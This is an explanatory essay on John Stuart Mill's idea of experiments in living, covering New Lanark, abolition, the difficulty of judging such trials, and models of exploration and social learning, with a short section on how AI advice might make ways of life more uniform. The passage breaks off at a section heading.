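# Keeping societies free to try different ways of living under powerful AI

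## What is an experiment in living, and why did Mill want many of them?

An experiment in living is a way of life, adopted by a person or a group, that departs from custom and has results that the participants and others can judge. Examples include a commune that owns everything jointly and a couple who keep separate houses. The idea comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–73), who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that there should be "different experiments of living" for the same reason that there should be different opinions: people make mistakes and need a way to find out which of their beliefs are wrong. Later writers have extended the idea to whole towns and states, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the question of whether people will keep trying such experiments.

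The trials are supposed to yield moral discovery, which means coming to know, or to be better justified in believing, something about how to live or how to treat others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, Mill held that all genuine knowledge, including ethical knowledge, comes from observation and experience. Some other philosophers think people get moral knowledge from reason or intuition alone. On Mill's view, the claim that a way of life is good needs evidence like any other claim, and that evidence has to come from people who have lived that way.

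Mill had been through something like an experiment in living himself. His father started him on Greek at three and Latin at eight, to prepare him to lead the next generation of radical reformers. At twenty, Mill realised that achieving all his reforming aims would not make him happy. Schliesser (2024) reports in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats this upbringing and its failure as the model of an experiment in living, while Ryan Muldoon applies the idea to whole societies.

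### The argument of *On Liberty*

Mill defends free opinion in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* and applies the same reasons to conduct in chapter 3. He begins chapter 3 by granting that nobody thinks actions should be as free as opinions, and that even an opinion loses its protection when it becomes incitement. In his example, a journalist should be free to write that corn dealers starve the poor, but someone who shouts it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment.

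Mill argues that people are fallible and that most of what they take for truth is half-truth. Until they get much better at seeing all sides of a question, he thinks, they are better off with several opinions to compare than with one that everybody shares. He thinks the same is true of ways of life. People should therefore be free to try an unusual life at their own risk, as long as they don't injure others, and the worth of that life should be proved in practice.

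The alternative to experimenting is following custom, which Mill respects more than his reputation suggests. He says it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before one was born, and that the young should be taught what human experience has established. He calls customs "presumptive evidence" of what other people's experience has taught them. But that experience may have been too narrow, or people may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the custom may not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. And a person who follows a custom only because it is the custom doesn't develop their judgement by doing so, even if the custom is good and suits them.

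The point about fit assumes that people differ. Mill remarks that people find coats and boots that fit only by having them made to measure or by picking from a large stock, and that a life is harder to fit than a coat. The routine that keeps one person's faculties in good order is a crushing burden to another. This gives Mill a reason to want many ways of life even after the trials have succeeded, since no single way would suit everyone. It also causes him some difficulty, because if people differ that much, one person's success is weaker evidence about what would suit the neighbours.

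Mill says that only a few people, compared with the whole of mankind, make experiments that would improve on established practice if others adopted them. He also thinks unoriginal people cannot see in advance what originality will do for them. If both are true, a society cannot sensibly permit only the promising experiments, because the people deciding would be bad at picking them. It has to give uncustomary things the freest possible scope and see, in time, which are fit to become customs.

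### Learning from trials and growing by choosing

Mill has two reasons for wanting all this, and they are easy to run together.

One reason Mill wanted many experiments is that everyone can learn from them. He offers this reason to readers who do not want liberty themselves, suggesting modestly that they "might possibly learn something" from people who use it. Experimenters start new practices and notice when old truths have stopped being true. They also keep existing practices alive, because people who never see an alternative forget why they do what they do. A fairly small number of experimenters could provide this benefit to everyone else.

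Mill's other reason is that people develop by choosing how to live. He argues that they exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make choices, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use. A person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except ape-like imitation. One who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, gather what he needs to decide, make the decision, and then hold to it. He gets this benefit even if the experiment fails and nobody else observes it, but only if he makes the choice himself.

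Mill imagines someone who is guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without ever using these faculties. If the guide really does know the path, the argument from learning gives little reason to object. Mill still objects, asking what such a person's worth as a human being would be. He then imagines machines, "automatons in human form", that build houses, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers, and he holds that exchanging actual men and women for them would be a considerable loss. Perfect advice would therefore remove much of the first reason for experiments but would not weaken the second.

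Mill states his claim about development confidently but supports it with little more than a comparison to muscles. A reader who values comfort or obedience above self-development has no particular reason to accept it. Mill acknowledges that these considerations will not convince the people who most need convincing, so he goes on to tell them what they could learn.

Mill supports the claim about learning with history. He says Europe kept improving because its "individuals, classes, nations" were extremely unlike one another. Each took its own path, tried and mostly failed to force the others onto it, and in time accepted the good things the others had found. He contrasts Europe with China, which he says had excellent customs but had made its people alike and then stood still for thousands of years. This is poor history, since it makes a single comparison, rules out no other explanation, and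 gets China wrong. The mechanism he describes is more plausible. People often first notice a fault in their own ways, or see that two ways of living could be combined, when they meet someone different.

Mill thought Europe was losing the advantage of variety. This is now called homogenisation, a fall in the differences between people, groups or their products. People of different ranks and trades had once lived in practically different worlds, he wrote, but now they "read the same things, listen to the same things" and hoped for and feared the same things. He blamed schooling, better communications and commerce, and above all the power of public opinion. None of these takes away anyone's legal freedom. But Mill shared the German writer Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that human development needs both freedom and "variety of situations", and he saw that variety shrinking every day in England.

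### The harm principle and the people Mill left out

In the opening chapter, Mill limits this freedom with a rule now known as the harm principle: society may use force or pressure against a person only to prevent harm to others. Others may argue or plead with him, or tell him he is a fool, but they may not compel him for his own good.

The rule covers public opinion as well as law. Mill thought a disapproving society could be harder to escape than an oppressive government, because it reaches further into the details of life. He admitted that nearly everything a person does may eventually affect somebody else, so he limited the rule's protection to conduct that directly affects only the person himself, or that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". From this he derived the liberty of adults to unite for any purpose that does not harm outsiders, provided nobody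 has forced or deceived them. This liberty entitles a group to set up a community that lives in an unusual way.

Mill exempts two groups from the principle. The first is children, who need protection from their own actions as well as from other people. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it raises a problem for families and communes that experiment, because their children take part without having chosen to.

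The second exemption is for what Mill calls "backward states of society". He compares whole peoples to minors and writes that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. On his account, liberty applies only once people can improve through "free and equal discussion". Mill had a professional interest in the matter, since he worked for almost thirty-five years for the East India Company, through which Britain ruled much of India, and rose to a senior post managing its dispatches.

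Few people now accept this exemption. In *Tolerant Imperialism*, Tunick (2006) responds to Mill's critics. Uday Mehta charges Mill with treating Indian experience as provisional, something for enlightened guides to correct, when Indians already had a way of life that made sense of their world. Bhikhu Parekh accuses him of imposing a "monistic vision of the good life". Tunick replies that by "civilising" Mill meant the rule of law and the habit of cooperation, that he did not want to turn Indians into Englishmen, and that he tolerated many Indian practices he disliked. This reply makes Mill's aims for India seem less harsh, but it does less to defend the passage in *On Liberty* where he says that liberty "has no application" to societies at an earlier stage.

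The objection has a long history. Forman-Barzilai, reviewing Jennifer Pitts's book *A Turn to Empire*, notes that Adam Smith, Edmund Burke and Jeremy Bentham had criticised European expansion, partly for the misery it brought to conquered peoples. The UN General Assembly (1960) made the rejection official when it declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

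Mill's own premises also count against his exemption for "backward" societies. If people are fallible, so are the officials who decide which societies are backward, and those officials benefit from judging them so. A population that lives by unfamiliar rules also provides the kind of evidence Mill wanted. Dropping the exemption wouldn't damage the rest of his argument and would probably strengthen it.

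### New Lanark, an experiment run from above

Robert Owen (1771–1858) talked of social experiments before Mill did. He managed the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, which had a village of some 2,000 people attached, and he presented the whole place as a trial of his principles. In *A New View of Society* (1813–16), Owen told his fellow factory owners that from the start he had viewed the population and the machinery as one system, whose parts he had to combine for the greatest profit. He urged them to give their "living machines" the same care they already gave the metal ones, and said that money spent on this care at New Lanark was returning more than fifty per cent.

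The changes were large, and many of them were good for the workers. The Open University's *Robert Owen and New Lanark* lists better housing, a company store with fair prices, a school, and an end to the employment of children under ten. Owen kept paying wages when an American trade embargo stopped the mills. He also clamped down on drinking and set rules for general conduct. A block of wood called the "silent monitor" hung above each machine, and its colour showed how the operator had behaved the day before: white for excellent, yellow for good, blue for indifferent, and black for bad. Overseers copied these ratings into "books of character".

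Mill's wording is nearly the opposite of Owen's. He wrote that "Human nature is not a machine to be built after a model," but a tree that has to grow according to its own inward forces. Schliesser suggests that *On Liberty* can be read as an attack on the spirit of Owen's early project. At New Lanark, Owen picked the way of life, decided what would count as success and wrote up the results. The workers were "so entirely at your mercy", as he said of factory hands in general.

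New Lanark is decent evidence that a mill could school its children, stop employing the youngest and still make money, but there is little evidence about whether life there was good. Schliesser points out that Owen published neither his methods nor his data. The Open University adds that little direct testimony from the workers survives and that Owen may well have exaggerated how bad things were before he came. In Mill's sense, the experiment in living was hardly the workers' own, because they had not adopted this way of life themselves but had it tried out on them by Owen.

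### Testing socialism in a village first

Owen later turned to founding communities that people joined by choice, and Mill thought much better of those. Mill's *Chapters on Socialism* (1879) divides socialists into two camps. Followers of Owen and of the French theorist Charles Fourier wanted self-governing villages of perhaps two to four thousand people, holding their land and workshops in common. Revolutionary socialists wanted one central authority to take over a whole country's production. The chapters are rough drafts for a book Mill planned in 1869, and his stepdaughter Helen Taylor published them six years after his death.

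Mill advised starting with the villages. A village scheme "can prove its capabilities by trial", first with a select group and then more widely if it works, and it need not disturb anyone else until it has worked. The revolutionary plan replaces the old order with the new all at once. Mill says that people who would attempt this based on an untested private opinion must be serenely confident in their own wisdom and reckless about other people's suffering.

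Mill had doubts about communism. He expected managers without a personal stake to avoid risks, and members to quarrel over who did the unpleasant jobs and how to educate the children. But he called it an open question whether communism might one day suit mankind best, and he wanted Fourier's scheme in particular to have a fair trial.

Mill also thought such trials could mislead, because the first villages would attract select people who badly wanted the experiment to succeed, whereas a plan for a whole society has to work with average people. A thriving commune of enthusiasts is therefore weak evidence that socialism would work for a whole country, though a failed one is stronger evidence against it. He also worried that communes bring private life under public authority to an unusual degree. Mill consistently wanted people to "try experiments for themselves" rather than leave rulers or majorities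 to do their thinking, and a community's experiment can leave its members less room for their own. He saw a partial remedy in letting people choose a community of like-minded members.

### Person, community, jurisdiction

Experiments in living come at three scales. At the personal scale, one individual or household departs from custom, as Mill himself did. In 1830 he fell in love with Harriet Taylor, who was married, and the three of them agreed that Mill could visit her at the couple's country house when her husband was away, and at their London home when her husband was at his club. The arrangement lasted for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the friendship was by all accounts platonic, but Mill still lost many of his friends over the scandal.

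The second scale is the community. An intentional community, such as a commune or a kibbutz, is a group that chooses to live together under its own rules and for shared purposes. One well-known example is New Harmony, which Owen founded in Indiana in 1825.

At the largest scale, a jurisdiction such as a state, province or city adopts a rule that its neighbours do not have. The Territory of Wyoming did so in 1869 when it gave women the vote, half a century before the United States as a whole. Policy federalism is the practice of letting jurisdictions set different policies so that people can compare the results.

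As experiments in living get larger, they include more people who never agreed to them. Harriet Taylor, her husband and Mill had all agreed to their arrangement. The adults at New Harmony had chosen to come, but their children had not. In a jurisdiction, the majority's decision also binds those who voted against it, and their main protection is a right of exit, meaning both the legal freedom and the practical ability to leave.

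### Where AI comes in

Mill wanted "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals", and in 1859 he feared that newspapers, schools and public opinion threatened them. Later readers have applied his worry to newer technology. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, asks whether digital media have overturned the assumptions behind Mill's case for free discussion. Levine, in *Victorians warn us about AI*, applies Mill's passage about automatons to AI tools that guide people along some good path.

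AI might reduce experiments in living in three ways. First, many people may ask the same few large language models (the systems behind chatbots) for advice, and so come to live more alike. Second, AI systems may steer people or policies towards a goal that somebody set in advance, even if a new way of life would have shown that goal to be wrong. Third, one authority or company may use AI to make decisions for many groups at once about how they live.

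## How can a way of living be tested, and what counts as a result?

A trial of a way of life shows whether people who lived that way for some years prospered or broke down, and whether they stayed or left. These facts alone can't establish a moral claim, which is about how people should live. Philosophers who think such trials can test moral claims usually ask what we would expect to happen if the claim were true, then check whether it did.

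According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) treated a value judgment as a prediction that if people act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and people will value them. The entry summarizes this as "try it, you'll like it". Whether the consequences follow is an ordinary question of cause and effect, but it is harder to establish whether people really value them, because people can misjudge their own lives, they may be afraid to complain, and the trial itself may change what they like.

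### Mill's breakdown as a failed prediction

Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's early life as a test of this kind, in this case of Jeremy Bentham's theory of pleasure. According to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, Bentham thought that all pleasures were of one kind and that it was arbitrary which objects a person took pleasure in. If he was right, a teacher should be able to teach a child to take pleasure in anything useful, and Mill's father tried to teach his son to take pleasure in the general good. For some years this seemed to have worked. In *Crisis In My Mental History*, a chapter of his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls his wish to reform the world and writes, "My conception of my own happiness was entirely identified with this object."

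Bentham's theory predicts that a person like Mill will be delighted at the thought of success. Mill realised at twenty that success would not make him happy, so Anderson counts his experience as evidence against the theory. She also counts it against Bentham that Mill found no cure for his depression in Bentham's theories.

Mill found help in poetry instead. *Wordsworth and a Depressed Philosopher* quotes him calling Wordsworth's poems "a medicine for my state of mind". On Anderson's reading, the poems gave him the pleasure of recognising that something is beautiful or noble, which has no place on Bentham's single scale. To enjoy a thing in that way, a person has to think it better than other things, so he ranks goods instead of just adding them up. A theory that ranks goods can therefore explain both why the training failed and why the poetry worked. Anderson proposes this as the test of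 a conception of the good. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, she says such a conception must be "personally compelling" and must also explain and resolve the predicament of the person who holds it.

A follower of Bentham could reply that Wordsworth gave Mill more pleasure than political economy did, which is a difference in amount. He could add that Mill's case refutes a theory of education but not the theory of value, because pleasure might be the only good even if no amount of drilling makes a young man enjoy law reform. Believing a true theory might even make people miserable. Anderson thinks that would be a serious fault in the theory, because a theory that people have to forget in order to live well cannot guide them. Readers who expect a theory of the good to guide a life will probably agree with her, but those who only expect it to be true may not see why Mill's state of mind matters.

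The breakdown also has other possible explanations. The *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* mentions Mill's hothouse upbringing and a hard year spent editing Bentham. The Victorian Web cites the critic Johnson, who notes that Mill's recovery began when he wept over a passage about a father's death, and connects this with Mill's own domineering father. Low moods also lift without treatment, and Mill wrote his account more than twenty-five years later, when he already had a theory that it could support.

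Even people who accept Mill's story draw different lessons from it. *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life* (Clark 2010) uses the failures of development in Mill's *Autobiography* to argue for perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing human capacities well. Mill's case is decent evidence that his father's training did not make him happy, but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative to Bentham's theory, because several alternatives fit the case.

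### Rules found by people who disagree

A crisis like Mill's bears mainly on the good (what makes a life go well) and little on the right (the rules for how people with different ideas of a good life should treat one another). In *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, Muldoon (2015) argues that group experiments can explore the right as well.

Muldoon argues against public reason, the view that political rules are justified by reasons all citizens share. He would instead rest the justification on people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. On his account, people with different values try out ways of living together, keep the arrangements that work, and go on revising them without reaching a final, unanimous agreement. In a passage Schliesser quotes, justification becomes part of repeated discovery, with "a permanent competition of perspectives".

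In a hypothetical block of flats, a few devout families live alongside nurses who work nights and students who give parties. The residents first try a rule of silence after ten in the evening, which doesn't help the nurses, who sleep by day. They then try silence at all hours, but the students ignore it. They settle on a calendar in which anyone can book quiet or noise. The families keep to it because it protects the Sabbath, while the students like being able to hold parties on Saturday night. The residents share too few principles for anyone to have worked out the calendar from those alone. They will have to start again when someone with new needs moves in, such as a drummer.

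This also helps explain a claim Muldoon finds in Mill, that a society's arrangements are better justified when fewer of its people share one idea of the good. If everyone in the block belonged to the same church, the calendar might work only because of what the church teaches. When people with different commitments can all live by a rule, its success is less likely to depend on one assumption that could be false.

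But a rule can also last because some of the people under it have no choice. If the nurses cannot afford to move, they may put up with a calendar that ruins their sleep, and the rule will look just as stable from outside. Muldoon's process therefore needs a way to check whether people accept a rule or are only putting up with it.

### Abolition as a trial of free labour

Anderson's later work on the abolition of slavery is largely about that difficulty. Burnard's *Sir John Gladstone and the Debate over the Amelioration of Slavery* describes the 1790s to the early 1830s as a time when the British were still arguing over whether slaves or free workers should do the empire's plantation work. Planters predicted that freed people would not work without compulsion and that the sugar colonies would be ruined. Many abolitionists predicted that free workers would produce more, and more cheaply, than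 slaves.

Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. It took effect the next year, but most of the freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. In Jamaica, which had spare land, many then left the estates to farm their own plots, and sugar output fell heavily. Output held up in Barbados, which had little spare land. The freed people worked hard for themselves, so the planters were wrong that they would not work. The abolitionists who had promised cheaper sugar were also wrong, at least about Jamaica.

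Jamaica would have counted against emancipation if success had been measured by sugar production, but the freed people used a different measure. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines the free-labour systems that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She finds that freed people's struggles over the terms of work shaped what everyone else understood freedom to mean. She argues that in all three places their participation produced more freedom than many white abolitionists' armchair arguments would have.

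Elizabeth Anderson uses the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet as an example of how armchair reasoning could go wrong. Condorcet opposed slavery, but he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most of those born into slavery in his day enslaved for decades. He also wanted immediate equal rights for women. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson attributes the difference to bias, because he accepted a delay for black slaves that he wouldn't accept for white women.

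Defenders of slavery such as George Fitzhugh also made a testable claim, that Southern slaves were better off than Northern wage workers. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. This is stronger evidence than most lived trials provide, because it compares two systems and comes from people who took great risks to choose between them. It shows that slavery was worse than Northern wage labour for the people who fled it, though not that Northern wage labour was good.

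It is less clear that results like these changed many minds. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Anderson's Lindley Lecture on British abolition opens with John Newton, a slave-ship captain who wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade while he was in it. He came to look back on it with horror once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. But he died in 1807, decades before emancipation, so the results of free labour in the West Indies cannot have changed his mind. The British public had also largely turned against slavery before the trial began. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Brown attributes the timing of the British campaign, which began in the late 1780s, to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

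Anderson's own explanation gives a large role to what she calls contention, which includes arguing against a rule, resisting it and disrupting life under it. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she argues that even familiar arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to overcome the biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. Slaves broke tools, walked off plantations and wrote testimonies, while abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. Anderson compares such pressure to the double-blind trial in medicine, because it counteracts a known bias even though it doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. The bias in this case is powerful people's habit of assuming that everyone accepts the arrangements that suit them.

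This reasoning risks being circular, because it is easy to call a movement a corrective when one already agrees with it. In an *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), Anderson asks whether the way moral beliefs changed could indicate progress without assuming that today's beliefs are right. She concedes that social movements are not progressive by nature, and suggests looking at whether a movement is speaking truth to power. That is a useful clue, but people can disagree about who holds power, and people without power can be wrong.

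Abolition is therefore a mixed example. Its results disproved several factual claims that people had used to defend slavery, and freed people taught others what freedom required, but neither first turned people against slavery.

### How the results can mislead

Most experiments in living are much harder to read than the traffic of fugitives to the North. To begin with, the participants usually choose themselves. Suppose that members of a commune rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average and their neighbours rate theirs at 5. The gap of 2 points has two parts:

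*observed gap = effect of the commune on its members + gap that would have existed anyway*

If the members are sociable, hopeful people who would have scored 6.5 at home, the commune has added only half a point. Nobody can observe the 6.5 directly, because the members did not stay at home.

People also leave ways of living that don't suit them, which can skew the results of interviewing only those who stay. Suppose a hundred people join, the life suits thirty of them, and sixty of the other seventy leave within five years. A visitor who then interviews the forty remaining members will find that three quarters are content, although the life suited fewer than a third of those who tried it. The people who left are often the most informative to interview and the hardest to find.

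Self-selection is a serious problem if the commune is supposed to show how everyone should live, and Mill raised this worry about socialist villages. But if the claim is only that such a life suits some people and that they should be free to lead it, those who want to join are the right people to study.

Adaptation is more troublesome, because it changes how people judge their own lives. People with few options often learn to want little, so their contentment may show only that they have given up hoping for more. Slaveholders who described their slaves as perfectly content were either relying on this sort of evidence or inventing it. A short trial can also make a way of living look worse than it is, because people have not yet adapted to it. Someone raised in private comfort may hate the first year of communal life and love the fifth.

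Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. This gives some weight to the views of people who have entered or left an unusual community as adults, but none of them has lived a whole life each way. A woman who leaves a convent at forty compares life in it when she was young with life outside it when she is older, and she judges both with a character that the convent helped to form.

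A control group would deal with some of these problems, but experiments in living rarely have one. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to marriages or religions, and a group that changes its way of life tends to change many things at once. A commune that pools its income probably also moves to the country, shares its meals and raises its children differently. If its members flourish, it is hard to know which change was responsible.

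Survival is the easiest result to count, but it can mislead badly. The founders of Georgia meant the colony to be free of slavery, as Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* recounts, but the colony gave up the attempt, while slavery lasted for centuries in the Americas. A way of life may survive because it makes money, keeps its members ignorant or punishes anyone who leaves, and a good one may die because its neighbours are richer or better armed. Survival figures for communes are useful evidence about whether people can keep such a life going, but they don't show whether it was worth keeping up.

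Lived trials are still useful. If a commune fails even though its members were enthusiasts, that is considerable evidence against its way of living. Evidence of any kind is better when people were free to leave, those who left can speak about it, and several groups with different values have tried something similar. One observation of a single contented community, based on its founder's reports, provides almost no evidence.

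### Does a trial only test means?

Better data would not satisfy everyone. A reader who commented on Schliesser's post argued that what counts as good must be a matter of principle, and that trial and error can compare ways of achieving it only once people agree on what it is. On this view, a mill owner could learn from New Lanark that schooling raises profits, but he could not learn from any experiment whether profits matter.

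Dewey held that people form and revise their ends while working out how to reach them. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow, her balance is poor, and there seems to be a hungry bear on the far side. As she considers what getting to the lake involves, she finds that she no longer much wants to go. In another of the entry's examples, a man who has always bought cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews, and while choosing it he comes to care more about style. He arrives at this new goal through his own deliberation, and it is more than a better means to his old one.

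Mill's life is a better example than either, because the stakes were higher. He began with a settled end, lived for it, and came to want something partly different. If the objection is that experience never changes people's final ends, his case refutes it.

A stronger objection is that the walker gives up the lake because she does not want to be hurt, so she has judged one end by another that she took for granted. Dewey admitted that judgment has to stop somewhere, at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear", but added that people can examine that attachment too, on another occasion. It seems right that people can revise any of their values, though never all of them at once.

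A lived trial is less help with someone whose ends never clash. A planter who lived comfortably off his slaves could truthfully report that he had tried the life and liked it. Dewey would tell him to consider the consequences for everyone affected, but the planter's own experience won't make him care about those. *Deweyan Experimentalism and the Problem of Method in Political Philosophy* raises a related objection to attempts to build a politics on Dewey's method, which is that they depend on what it means to solve problems intelligently, and that phrase already assumes a good deal about what is valuable. A lived trial can therefore correct ends as well as means, but only for people who already care about something the results bear on.

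### What would a trial discover?

The word "discovery" suggests that something was already there to be found. Philosophers disagree about what that something could be in morality, and what a trial can do depends on the answer.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes or agrees to. For a realist, slavery was already wrong when hardly anybody thought so, and people later discovered this in the ordinary sense of the word. But the realist has to explain how living in a certain way could reveal such a fact. The most promising explanation is that much of what makes an arrangement wrong, such as fear or humiliation, is most apparent to the people who experience it. A realist might also think that people grasp the basic principles by reason. LaFollette, in *Pragmatic Ethics*, describes the traditional view that the truth of a principle such as utility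 is logically prior to experience, even if people learn it through experience. On that view, trials could teach people how to apply the principle but could not overturn it.

Constructivists think that moral truths depend on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Anderson takes this kind of position when she calls moral inquiry an inquiry into "what we can will together". On her view, a trial bears directly on the moral question because it shows which rules people can live with. If hundreds of thousands of people organise to reject a rule, she says, that is very strong evidence against it. But the suitable conditions are hard to specify. Slaveholders also sincerely rejected emancipation, and a constructivist has to explain why their refusal counts for less. The obvious answer is that they were defending a power over others that nobody should have, but that is itself a moral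 judgment.

Pragmatists such as Dewey judge a change by whether it solves the problem that prompted it, not by a fixed standard. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, explains that Dewey thought value judgments could be true or false in a pragmatic sense, but did not think this committed him to special moral facts. In *Moral progress*, Kitcher develops the idea through the abolition of slavery, the widening of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. He describes progress as moving away from a problem, whereas others describe it as moving toward a goal. A society can get rid of a cruel law without knowing what a perfect society would be like.

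This approach is well suited to experiments in living, because the experimenters usually know what they want to escape but have only a vague idea of where they will end up. It is also politically attractive. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, discusses a similar proposal by the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who identifies progress by whether a change involves learning and problem-solving. She aims partly to let people judge progress without arrogantly measuring every culture against their own.

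But somebody has to decide what counts as a problem. For American slaveholders, runaway slaves were a problem, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was meant to solve it. Kitcher would have a wider group decide. According to *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he thinks people gain moral insight through inclusive conversations in which they open themselves to one another's needs and feelings. People in a conversation that included the runaways would hardly have agreed to the Act. A slaveholder might ask why he should include them. Kitcher could answer that people have learned the value of inclusion from what happened without it, but those results look like a failure only to someone who already thinks the excluded people count.

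## How much variety does a society need in order to learn?

A society can learn from new ways of life only if some people try them, and those people usually give up a life they already know is tolerable. Economists and computer scientists describe this as a choice between exploration, which means trying uncertain options to learn about them, and exploitation, which means using the option that now looks best. Researchers often model the choice as a "bandit problem", named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and can learn about each one only by playing it.

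### A familiar life and an uncertain one

Suppose ten communities share a familiar way of life that gives each 1 unit of well-being a year. A new way of life would give 2 a year if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and a community that tries it will know which after one year. All ten communities can see the result, and they have ten years ahead of them.

If the new life has a 40 per cent chance of working, it is worth 0.8 on average in the first year, 0.2 less than the current one, so a community that considers only that year will stay as it is. This is a mistake, because trying the new life also brings a 40 per cent chance of an extra 1 in each of the nine remaining years, which is worth 3.6 on average.

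If the chance of success is only 5 per cent, the community that runs the trial can expect to lose 0.9 and gain only 0.45. Any community that counts only its own gains should therefore refuse to run it. But the other nine can copy a success, so the trial is well worth running for the ten together, who can expect to gain 4.5, five times the loss.

Even a community that would gain from a trial may prefer to wait. At a 20 per cent chance, a community that tries the new life loses 0.6 and gains 1.8, but one that lets a neighbour go first gets the same information without the loss. If all ten communities wait, none of them finds out whether the new life is better. Economists call this a free-rider problem.

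Real results come in more slowly. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse a model in which a good new option produces successes at random times and a bad one never produces any. While no success comes, everyone's confidence in the new option falls, and eventually they should give up. Groups that cooperate should stop when their confidence falls to

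*μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)*

Here *s* is the value of the familiar option, *g* is the average value of the new one if it is good, and *N* is the number of groups. *μ* is the rate at which the groups discount the future divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. If successes come once in ten years on average and the groups discount the future by 10 per cent a year, *μ* is 1. With that *μ*, and with *s* = 1 and *g* = 2 from the example above, the formula reduces to 1/(*N* + 2).

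A lone group should keep experimenting until its confidence falls to one third, and ten cooperating groups until it falls to one twelfth. A group that cares only about immediate payoffs would stop at one half. Keller and his co-authors show that groups that act separately but all follow the same strategy stop at one third, as a lone group would. They do better if they take turns giving up immediate payoffs to experiment.

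Free-riding may be a milder problem than Keller's model suggests. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) identifies an "encouragement effect", in which a group may experiment more today if its results will lead others to experiment, because it will learn from their trials too. Keller's model has no such effect, since the first success leaves other groups nothing useful to add. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) finds that shared knowledge can greatly reduce free-riding when it speeds up later innovations. Experiments in living are probably closer to Li's case, since a first success with shared childcare would still leave other groups plenty to work out.

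People who start communes also rarely make these calculations. Robert Owen was far more confident than his evidence justified, and people like him run experiments that someone who calculated carefully would leave to others.

These models also assume that a new option is either good for every group or bad for every group, which Mill would have denied. If communities differ, they have less to gain by waiting for a neighbour's result, but each successful trial is also less useful to the others.

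### Giving up on a good idea too soon

Communities that run trials can still learn the wrong thing from them. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman describes four medical researchers who can use an old treatment they understand well or a new one that may be better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour the new treatment test it, while the other two carry on with the old one and learn nothing about the new one.

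The new treatment is better, but by chance both tests come out slightly against it. When the four researchers share their results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again. With the odds in the example, this happens 16 per cent of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to 0.56, so she would have run another test and might have discovered the mistake.

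Zollman then simulated small communities of this kind, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In one arrangement the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, and in another they saw everyone's results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but when the fully connected communities settled on it, they did so much faster. Among all possible networks of six researchers, those with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower. A run of bad results made about four times as many people switch treatments in a fully connected network as in the most reliable one.

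Something similar happened in the study of stomach ulcers. For decades doctors had pursued two theories of their cause, bacteria and acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and reported that no bacteria lived in the human stomach. But he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Nearly everyone believed him, and research on the bacterial theory almost stopped until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering that bacteria were the main cause. Palmer's readers behaved reasonably, but too many of them drew the same conclusion from the same study.

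In later work, Zollman calls the remedy transient diversity, which means variety that lasts long enough for people to test the options properly and then gives way to agreement. Limited communication can produce it, and so can stubbornness. Zollman's survey of the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) includes "unreasonably" strong opinions and even confirmation bias among the traits that can keep a neglected option alive. For example, a religious commune that carries on after a bad first winter provides evidence about its way of life that a more sensible group would have left too early to collect. But people who are both isolated and stubborn may never agree, because too little evidence reaches them to change their minds.

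People should aim to agree on how to treat ulcers, but Mill did not want them to agree on how to live. The models cover his argument about learning but not his argument that lives have to fit the people who lead them.

### Getting stuck on a small hill

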